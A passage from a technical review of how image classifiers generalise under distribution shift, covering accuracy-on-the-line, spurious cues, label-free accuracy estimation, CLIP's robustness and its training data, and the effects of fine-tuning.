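| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
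| iWildCam, animals photographed by automatic cameras | Cameras in other places | 0.881 (pretrained), 0.536 (trained from scratch) |

The last row is much looser than the others, and there pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

Using bigger networks, training for longer and changing other settings moved models along the line but not above it. Adding data from the same source had the same effect in tests that used between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Collecting more such images should therefore improve accuracy on shifted data but not effective robustness. Data from another source sometimes moves models off the line, as the iWildCam result shows, but networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or FMoW stayed on it.

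### Why there might be a line at all

The definition of accuracy does not require a linear trend between models' accuracies on two data sources. Older theory only limits how far the two accuracies can differ, and that limit is very loose unless the sources are nearly identical. Miller and colleagues offer a toy model in which a linear trend does appear.

There are two equally common classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. An "image" is a list of *d* numbers, *x*, drawn from a normal distribution centred on *y*μ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·*x*, and its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the area under the normal curve. The shift multiplies the centre μ by α, pushes it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread σ by γ. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

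$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The last fraction measures how closely the random push aligns with the classifier's direction. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so this fraction is around 1/√*d*, or about 0.003 when *d* is 100,000. Ignoring it leaves a straight line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

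The result depends on the shift Δ being unrelated to anything the classifiers learned. An attacker who knows the classifiers can choose Δ to lower their accuracy, and then the linear trend disappears. A model pretrained on data that reveal Δ can be above the line, which is one reason web-trained models may not follow the trend.

The toy model predicts that the line also breaks if the shift changes the shape of the spread as well as its size. Miller and colleagues tested this on real images. Adding noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 gave a poor linear fit (R² = 0.44). When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93. These results are good support for one part of the toy model, but they don't explain why fog gives a line and plain noise does not.

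The worst exception among the real shifts was Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images whose test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. In-distribution accuracy was therefore nearly useless for choosing a system for a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread in scores.

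### When the better model does worse

A model's accuracy can also fall on the new source as it rises on the old one. In an invented task of telling cows from camels, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. One model uses only the animal's appearance and is right 85% of the time on any background. Another also uses the background, and is right on 95% of images with the usual background and 45% of the rest.

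| Share of images with the usual background | Model that ignores the background | Model that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (original source) | 85% | 90% |
| 88% | 85% | 89% |
| 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 85% | 70% |

The spurious cue improves accuracy until the share of images with usual backgrounds drops below 80%. Under a mild shift, the model with the higher test score is still more accurate on the new data, and a set of such models would show the usual trend of accuracy on new data rising with test accuracy. Only a larger shift reverses the models' ranking.

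Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such reversals on Camelyon17. They took ten copies of one network that differed only in their random seeds, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy at the new hospital. Because in-distribution accuracy varied little, the team also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. Over the wider range these covered, accuracy at the new hospital clearly rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell.

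Their explanation for why earlier studies missed this trade-off is convincing. The downward slopes vanished and the points formed a vertical band when they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten copies together. Studies that train every model to its best test score discard the models that would have shown the trade-off.

Four of five further datasets showed reversals to some extent. On one of them, Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird, stopping training at the best test score gave a model with lower accuracy on the shifted data than one saved at another point in the same run. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are, and their clearest plots come from last layers trained in a way few developers would use. Still, their results show that a developer can't assume the upward trend without checking. Spurious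 cues can't be the only cause, because Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that, for a linear classifier, noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can also produce a large error on the new source.

### Whether a tidy trend can hide spurious cues

For years, researchers who designed training methods to ignore spurious cues found that ordinary training did as well or better on the standard benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this to the benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue, and show that a strong upward trend cannot appear when those conditions hold. In the cow and camel example, a benchmark in which 88% of images have the usual background would rank the model that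 relies on backgrounds above the other one. Most of the datasets they checked from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, showed the trend.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the patients in those X-rays already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A model that relies on the tubes can miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Testing it on new X-rays with as many chest tubes would not reveal this problem.

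The argument is sound as a rule for choosing tests of methods that remove spurious cues, but the other benchmarks are still useful. If a developer expects conditions like those in a benchmark with an upward trend, the trend is good news, because whatever cues the models use still work there. But the trend isn't evidence that the models will do well in conditions where those cues fail.

One dataset can also contain both cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups of images on which the upward trend reverses. Their program, OODSelect, uses a record of which models got which shifted images right. It chooses a fixed number of images to make accuracy on the group correlate as negatively as possible with in-distribution accuracy. The team checked each group on models that were not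 used to choose it.

For chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from the training data, the correlation was 0.86 over all images but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000, or 77% of the total. The largest group with a clearly negative correlation contained about a quarter of the images in a set of wildlife photographs from a new camera location, and 6% of those in a set of sketches. Random groups still had a positive correlation, and groups made of the images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlations. Models with better overall X-ray scores did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest cavity.

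In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, warns that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. But a correlation gives only the direction and consistency of a trend, not its size in percentage points. If accuracy over all the X-rays rose by 5 points from the weakest model to the strongest while accuracy on the chosen 77% fell by 1 point, accuracy on the other 23% would have to rise by about 25 points. Choosing the better model would then make very little difference to most patients' accuracy, though it would be slightly worse for them. The search also picks the images after seeing the errors, so it finds the most unfavourable grouping available. Results on held-out models show that the grouping is real, and a hospital would still want to know which patients are in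 it.

### Which test set should be the reference

All these comparisons need an in-distribution accuracy, which is easy to define when every model was trained on the same data but much harder when one was trained on ImageNet and another on captioned web images. Researchers still used ImageNet as the reference for both, and by that measure zero-shot CLIP models had large effective robustness.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, object that the choice of reference test determines which models look more robust. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models that they had trained on 15 million captioned Flickr images from the YFCC collection. At equal accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models were more accurate than the ImageNet models on ImageNetV2. They also built a second reference test from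 YFCC images, using captions that matched ImageNet class names as labels. At equal accuracy on that test, the ImageNet models were mostly more accurate on ImageNetV2.

A model usually scores lower on a test that doesn't match its training data. The baseline then predicts that it will have low accuracy on shifted data, and the model exceeds this prediction without being any better at handling new images.

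Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both references at once:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x, y)) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b$$

Here *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests, and a regression sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The baseline becomes a flat plane where it used to be a line. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with models trained on 15 million images from LAION, a larger web collection. These are the averages, in points, over ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, a set of sketches and a set of artistic renditions:

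| Training data | Effective robustness, ImageNet as the only reference | Effective robustness, two references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, in the comparison with YFCC | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, in the comparison with LAION | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The plane also predicted much better than the single line. On the artistic renditions in the LAION comparison, it explained 98% of the variation between models, while the line explained 22%.

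This result may be partly an artifact of the regression. The collection a model trained on can be identified from its two reference scores together, so the regression can absorb any difference between the groups. Results for models left out of the regression make this less of a concern. For downloaded CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though 7.5 points remained on the artistic renditions. Models that blend a CLIP network with a version of itself fine-tuned on ImageNet kept 4.7 points on average. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about these blended models because their training distribution isn't clear.

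The correction requires knowing what each model trained on, so it can't be applied to models with private training data, including OpenAI's original CLIP. It also doesn't change the web-trained models' scores, and the LAION model still gives better answers on sketches. But the difference in training data accounts for nearly all of that advantage, so the result gives no reason to think the training method extrapolates better.

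### Estimating accuracy without labels

Every measure so far needs correct labels for the new images, which in practice are harder to get than the images. A clinic can collect thousands of scans in a week but may wait months for specialists to label them. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate a model's accuracy on new images from its predictions alone.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to do this by comparing models with one another. The share of images on which two networks give the same answer needs no labels. When they plotted this agreement on the new images against agreement on the original ones, the pairs of networks fell on a line whenever accuracy did, and for neural networks the two lines had nearly the same slope and height. The procedure is as follows:

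1. Collect at least three networks, a labelled set of original images and an unlabelled set of new ones.
2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on both sets and convert it to the probit scale.
3. Fit a line to the pairs. If they scatter widely, distrust the estimate.
4. Convert a network's in-distribution accuracy to the probit scale, apply the line, and convert back.

Suppose the line through the pairs has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.3. A network with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy has a probit value of 1, so its estimated out-of-distribution probit value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.6, which converts back to 72.6% accuracy. A refined version also uses the network's own agreement with each of the others. Developers who have only one network can use copies saved during its training, though the errors are somewhat larger.

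The main alternative, by Garg and colleagues in 2022, uses a single model's confidence. If a model is right on 90% of the original images, the method finds the level that the model's confidence exceeds on 90% of those images, say 0.62. It then estimates accuracy on the new images as the share on which the model's confidence exceeds 0.62. If that share is 78%, the estimated accuracy is 78%. Baek and colleagues compared this method with the refined agreement method. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

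| New data | Tight line? | Agreement between models | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Yes | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Yes | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | Yes | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| ImageNetV2 | Yes | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| FMoW satellite images | Yes | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | No | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| iWildCam animal photographs | No | 4.95 | 12.12 |

Both methods usually estimate accuracy to within about 2 points when the accuracy line fits tightly. The agreement method has a built-in warning, since agreement scattered widely on the last two datasets, just as accuracy did. But the warning can miss errors. On CIFAR-10.2, the pairs of models lay on an almost perfect line (R² = 0.996), but its slope differed from that of the accuracy line, and the estimates were off by nearly 4 points. The confidence method fails when a model stays confident while making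 more mistakes, and Baek and colleagues found it unreliable for models with low accuracy on the shifted data.

No method that estimates accuracy from models' agreement or confidence can be reliable for every shift. If every "cat" label became "dog", the models would agree as often and as confidently as before, but their accuracy would fall.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far, covering ten label-free methods, 29 datasets and 1,444 models. It measures how well each method ranks the models by accuracy, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect ordering, and counts a method as effective above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10 images with synthetic corruptions, compared with five on ImageNetV2 and four on CIFAR-10.1. Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on synthetic shifts and generally fail on natural ones.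 That is too harsh on the agreement method, which scored 0.996 on ImageNetV2, 0.973 on ObjectNet and 0.926 on artistic renditions. However, ranking models correctly is easier than estimating their accuracy correctly. Where the upward trend holds, ranking the models by their original test scores would give nearly the right order.

Labelling a small random sample of the new images is a low-effort alternative to label-free estimates. If a model is right on about 70% of the new images, a sample of 300 gives its accuracy with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the estimate is typically off by about 2 points. That is roughly as good as the label-free methods on the datasets that suit them, and it also works on tissue slides from a new hospital.

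## Larger training sets: extrapolation or coverage

Until 2021, very few models did much better on other test sets than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. That year OpenAI released CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet. The two had the same accuracy on the ImageNet validation images, so a difference in ImageNet accuracy couldn't explain any difference on other test sets.

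Two of the other test sets contain art instead of ordinary photographs. ImageNet-R (R for "renditions") has paintings, patterns and other artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
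| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

CLIP classified drawings and other renditions correctly more than twice as often as the ResNet did. The ImageNet-A figure overstates CLIP's advantage because that set consists of photographs that a smaller ResNet misclassified.

When OpenAI announced CLIP, it compared ImageNet-trained models to students who pass an exam by studying only past papers. CLIP was not trained for the ImageNet benchmark. But it also differed from earlier models in the number and variety of its training images, its use of captions and its training objective, and any of these could have caused the improvement.

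### Captions, training objective or images

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes of CLIP's robustness one at a time. To isolate the effect of captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network to match these images with their texts, as CLIP does, and another to predict the class labels of the same images. The two kinds of model had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model with OpenAI's text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

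These models were weak. The one trained on the full Flickr texts reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the conclusion depends on the same trend holding at higher accuracies.

In another test, Fang and colleagues used the 15 million captioned images from YFCC, which do make CLIP models more robust than ImageNet models. They pretrained a network on the images alone, teaching it to give two altered copies of a picture similar features. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and labelled an image if its caption contained exactly one, which gave them 1.7 million labelled images, about 11% of the collection. After fine-tuning on these, the network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

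The wording of the class names also made little difference. Some of the more than one hundred variations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing a model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Networks pretrained on ImageNet with contrastive objectives similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images, since training on a random subset only moves a model along the line. The remaining explanation was the source of the images. On this account, captions helped indirectly, by letting OpenAI collect a very varied set of images without paying people to label them.

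Later results also suggest that robustness comes from the training data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models pretrained on any of six web collections were robust to ImageNet's distribution shifts, while those pretrained on ImageNet images with Flickr texts were not. DINOv3, trained on images without captions, scores within about 2 points of the caption-trained Perception Encoder on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Using ImageNet as the only reference test exaggerates the web models' effective robustness, but the training data still explains their advantage after this is corrected.

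### How many images, and how varied

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, looked for the smallest training set that could produce a robust classifier. They built JANuS, a collection limited to 100 ImageNet classes, with images from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC. They trained ResNet-50 networks with ordinary class labels, then averaged their accuracy over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

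| Training data | Images (approximate) | Accuracy on the original 100 classes | Average accuracy on the shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.12 million | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| ImageNet and OpenImages, 100 classes | 0.24 million | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet and LAION, 100 classes | 0.48 million | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS and YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |
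| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| A larger ImageNet with many more classes, then ImageNet | 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |

When each was trained on 1.2 million images, the JANuS network was less accurate than the ImageNet network on the original test but 15 points more accurate on the shifted sets. Training the ImageNet network on ten times as many images from the ImageNet family raised its accuracy on the shifted sets by only about 3 points. The network trained on 2.4 million images roughly matched a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million.

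The comparison only partly separates variety from quantity. All the images in JANuS belong to the 100 tested classes, whereas ImageNet's are spread over 1,000, so the JANuS network had about ten times as many examples of each tested class. CLIP can also recognise thousands of things outside those 100 classes. Still, Feuer and colleagues found that captions gave no advantage at any training size. Their models were much more accurate than those Fang and colleagues trained on Flickr texts, though on an easier task. They also found that network design matters. After training on the same 1.2 million ImageNet images, a recent transformer scored 55% on sketches and the much older VGG-16 scored 25.1%.

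On a different task, robustness depended on the number of pretraining images and hardly on their variety. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on many datasets and fine-tuned each on iWildCam's animal photographs. They then compared scores on the cameras used in training with those on cameras elsewhere. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave about the same effective robustness as no pretraining, but 25,000 gave a clear improvement, even though the fine-tuning set had 129,000 images.

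With the number of images fixed, neither using four times as many classes nor drawing each class from three times as many subclasses changed robustness. When the task was to recognise animals, networks pretrained only on ImageNet's inanimate objects were as robust as those pretrained only on its animals. CLIP models pretrained on as many as 400 million web images fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet.

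The two sets of results probably concern different benefits of data. A zero-shot model can learn about drawings only from its pretraining images, so their source matters a great deal. In the iWildCam experiments, models learned about the animals from fine-tuning, while pretraining presumably taught them general-purpose features, which can also be learned from pictures of furniture. Even computer-generated fractals helped, though less than the same number of natural images. That benefit is hard to attribute to coverage, since fractals don't look like animals photographed at night. The benefit doesn't appear on every shift, however. On the FMoW satellite images, pretrained networks stay on the same line as the others.

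### The case for coverage

Researchers collected ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch to differ from ImageNet's photographs, but the images may still resemble those on the web. If a training set gathered from the web contains many drawings, and models do better on test images that resemble their training images, then a high score on ImageNet-Sketch could come from coverage alone.

Web collections contain many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that renditions such as drawings, paintings and graphics make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, a web collection with near-duplicates removed, and at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. That is about 16 million images in LAION-200M and about 5,000 in ImageNet. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues,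 2023) found near-copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M and of 0.04% in ImageNet.

In the 2023 study, CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled images in LAION. It correctly classified about 35% of the least similar sketches and up to 69% of those with a copy in the dataset. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also suggests that data overlap explains part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts, and finds that CLIP is not robust to synthetic shifts.

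The evidence that the web also covers odd views is weaker. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how similar each test image was to its nearest training image and found that ImageNet-A and ObjectNet were about as close to ImageNet as to LAION. However, they measured similarity with a CLIP model's features, which may respond more to an object's style than to its angle.

A correlation between accuracy and similarity to the training images doesn't prove that the accuracy comes from coverage. A sketch unlike anything on the web may just be so strange that any model would get it wrong. A better test is to delete the similar images from the training set, retrain, and measure how much accuracy drops.

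### Deleting similar images, then a whole style

The 2023 study did this with LAION-200M, to which the team added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image that was more similar to the test image than that one. The remaining images were no closer to the test set than ImageNet's are. For ImageNet-Sketch, they deleted 8.3 million of about 201 million images.

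A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.2% before the deletions. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would score about 14%. Deleting the test-like images therefore removed about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. On ImageNet-R, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

The 2024 study removed a whole style of image from the training data. The team labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether the image kept fine texture. They trained a classifier on these labels and set its threshold so that about 98% of the images it marked natural really were. The classifier found 57 million natural images in LAION-200M. The team then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each and tested them on standard test sets after removing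 images of the wrong kind from those sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. Rendition accuracy fell by about the same proportion for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

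The studies got different results because they removed different images from their training sets. The 2023 procedure removed the drawings most like the test drawings and kept the others. The 2024 team ran their classifier on a collection pruned for all six test sets at once and found that at least 6.4% of it, more than 11 million images, was still renditions. A model trained on that collection had seen photographs of dogs and drawings of many other things, and could perhaps combine the two to recognise a drawn dog, whereas a model trained only on natural images had seen no drawings.

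If this explanation is right, CLIP extrapolates fairly well to new combinations of familiar styles and objects, and poorly to a new style. Neither study tested this directly. The model trained only on natural images still scored 17.8%, far above chance. Natural images also seem to help models learn from renditions, because models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same score.

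Drawings in the training data don't explain CLIP's results on photographs, however. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as those trained on all of LAION. Testing whether coverage explains these results would require removing photographs with odd views and unusual settings from the training data, and that category is hard to define. The 2023 study makes the same point about ImageNet-A, whose photographs have no common style that a classifier could pick out.

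### Concepts that are rare on the web

Training data can lack an object as well as a style. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares a model's zero-shot accuracy on each concept with how often the concept appears in the pretraining data. Accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of images by the same factor. If accuracy is 40% for a concept with 1,000 images and rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase, reaching 50% takes 9,000 more images and reaching 60% takes another 90,000. Accuracy is much lower, on average, for concepts that never appear in the pretraining data than for those that do.

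Concepts that are rare online may also be harder to recognise, so this correlation could overstate the effect of frequency. Feuer and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training a CLIP-style model on 10 million YFCC images after deleting every image whose caption contained the name of an ImageNet class.

| Test | Model trained without ImageNet class names | Model trained on all 15 million YFCC images |
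|---|---|---|
| 100 varied ImageNet classes | 32.9% | 74.1% |
| 100 dog breeds | 3.4% | 8.6% |

Guessing would score 1% on either test. The loss is large, and part of it comes from the smaller training set. But the model was still right a third of the time on the varied classes, presumably because it had learned related words and could rule out the classes that didn't fit. Ruling out classes works much less well for dog breeds, which look alike. The model may also have seen many of the deleted objects in pictures whose captions didn't name them.

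OpenAI gave handwritten digits as an example of images that CLIP's pretraining data did not cover. Zero-shot CLIP classified 88% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. Some kinds of images are rare in web collections too, and they are not necessarily the kinds that are rare in ImageNet.

### Spurious cues from the web

A model that trains on web photographs also learns which things usually appear together on the web. Radford and colleagues warned that a zero-shot model can still rely on spurious cues if its pretraining data and the test images share them. The 2024 paper *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* looked for such cues using CounterAnimals, a set of photographs of animals against common and less common backgrounds.

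*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model it tested on CounterAnimals did more than 5 points worse on the unusual group. Backgrounds can't be the whole reason, because two of the models had gaps of about 10 and 6 points that hardly changed when the researchers masked out everything except the object. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to the animal's angle, its size in the picture and confusion between similar species. The dataset's creators designed it to challenge CLIP models, so the gap isn't an estimate of what these models lose on ordinary photographs.

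Pictures that differ only in their background give a cleaner measure. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto scenes of water or land. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP correctly identified 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% on land. It correctly identified 99.1% of land birds on land and 90.5% on water. The wrong background alone therefore lowered the accuracy of a model trained on 400 million images by 9 to 18 points.

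*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models were more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, but much worse when a class name had two meanings or the picture contained writing. Larger CLIP models did better in all of these cases.

### Whether every new image is extrapolation

The experiments above treat an image as unlike the training data if it differs in style, object or setting. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses a geometric definition, in which a prediction is interpolation if the input lies inside the convex hull of the training examples and extrapolation if it lies outside. An image made of *d* numbers is a point in *d* dimensions. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around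 the points.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull. A simplified case shows why. Let every point consist of *d* independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, so that a new point *x* is about √*d* from the centre. Now measure how far each of the *n* training points extends in the direction of *x*. Each measurement is a single standard normal number, and the largest of *n* such numbers is about √(2 ln *n*). The new point is beyond all of them, and so outside the hull, if

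$$\sqrt{d} > \sqrt{2\ln n}, \quad\text{or}\quad n < e^{d/2}$$

With 400 million training points, the largest measurement is about 6.3, while in 100 dimensions the new point is at about 10. Reaching that far would take roughly 5 × 10²¹ training points. Real images are not independent random numbers, but Balestriero and colleagues make the same claim for any dataset with more than 100 dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that once there are more dimensions than training examples, nearly every new point is outside the hull and computing the hull is useless.

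This result doesn't help to decide between extrapolation and coverage. Under the geometric definition, ordinary ImageNet validation photographs and pencil sketches both require extrapolation, yet the ResNet-101 classified 76.2% of the photographs correctly and only 25.2% of the sketches. The definition also groups images in ways that have little to do with recognising objects. An equal blend of two training photographs, one of a dog and one of a lorry, lies inside the hull, while a new photograph of the same dog almost certainly lies outside it. The hull also changes if one uses a network's features instead of pixel values.

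Balestriero and colleagues present the result as a challenge to using the hull to judge how well a model generalises. The result does not show that networks which succeed on new photographs can also handle new styles. To test that, researchers need to specify what was missing from the training data, as the 2024 style experiment does.

### How fine-tuning erodes the gain

Developers often adapt a pretrained model to their own task, and this can remove much of its effective robustness. Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features using ImageNet's labelled images. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on the closely related ImageNetV2. It fell on the drawings, the renditions, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, with losses ranging from 1.9 points on ImageNet-A to 4.7 points on the renditions.

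These losses are modest in absolute terms. Effective robustness nearly disappeared mainly because ImageNet accuracy rose a lot while average accuracy on the shifted datasets didn't. With 16 labelled examples per class, the classifier only matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, and it was less robust.

Fine-tuning the whole network has a similar effect. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that pretrained models show effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lose it by the time training converges. Models pretrained on larger, more varied and more difficult data had more effective robustness. While they were effectively robust, the models correctly classified 10% of the examples that no other model in the comparison got right.

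*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) offers an explanation for why fine-tuned models can do worse on unfamiliar images. Fine-tuning usually starts by attaching a new last layer with random weights. Early in training, that layer's errors cause large changes in the pretrained layers beneath it. Those changes alter the features of images like the training images more than the features of unfamiliar ones, so the last layer ends up fitted to features that unfamiliar images don't share.

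The proposed remedy is to train only the last layer first, with the rest of the network frozen, and then fine-tune everything. This changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did, and accuracy was higher on both familiar and shifted data.

That can't be the only mechanism, because Radford and colleagues' linear classifier lost effective robustness even though the features were frozen. A last layer trained on ImageNet can learn to rely on cues that work only on ImageNet, even if the layers beneath it don't change. Freezing the features isn't always safer, either. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of adapting a model on six types of image, such as photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Training only the last layer gave the lowest robustness to other types of image (61%), and full fine-tuning gave the highest (73%). The 2022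 study also found that full fine-tuning can do better when the pretrained features are weaker or the shift is small. Developers who care about accuracy on shifted data therefore have to measure it for their own model and task.

Another remedy is to average the model before and after fine-tuning. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) combines the zero-shot network's parameters θ₀ with the fine-tuned network's parameters θ₁, one parameter at a time:

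$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting α to 0 gives the zero-shot model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. If a parameter is 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards, α = 0.5 makes it 0.4. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses 0.5 as its default.

Averaging the parameters of the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks works because the second started from the first, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. When only the last layer has changed, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The averaged model needs no extra computation in use, because it is a single network of the original size. The benefit may also go beyond coverage, since blended models of this kind kept some effective robustness in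 the comparison with two reference tests.

The same risk exists outside ImageNet. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) describes a model trained on a varied mix of datasets to reconstruct images from fast MRI scans. Fine-tuning the model on any one of four new datasets improved its performance on that dataset but worsened it on all the others.

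## Adversarial perturbations and rare natural inputs compared

Wider training data has made vision models far better at recognising drawings, odd angles and unusual settings, but an attacker can still make a model mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by slightly altering the pixels. Altered photographs and rare natural ones both expose errors that ordinary tests miss, and some researchers think these errors have the same cause. If they do, training a model to resist small alterations should also help it recognise rare natural images, such as a photograph of an overturned lorry. The evidence supports a shared cause fairly well for random noise but poorly for natural photographs.

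### Adversarial risk and tail risk

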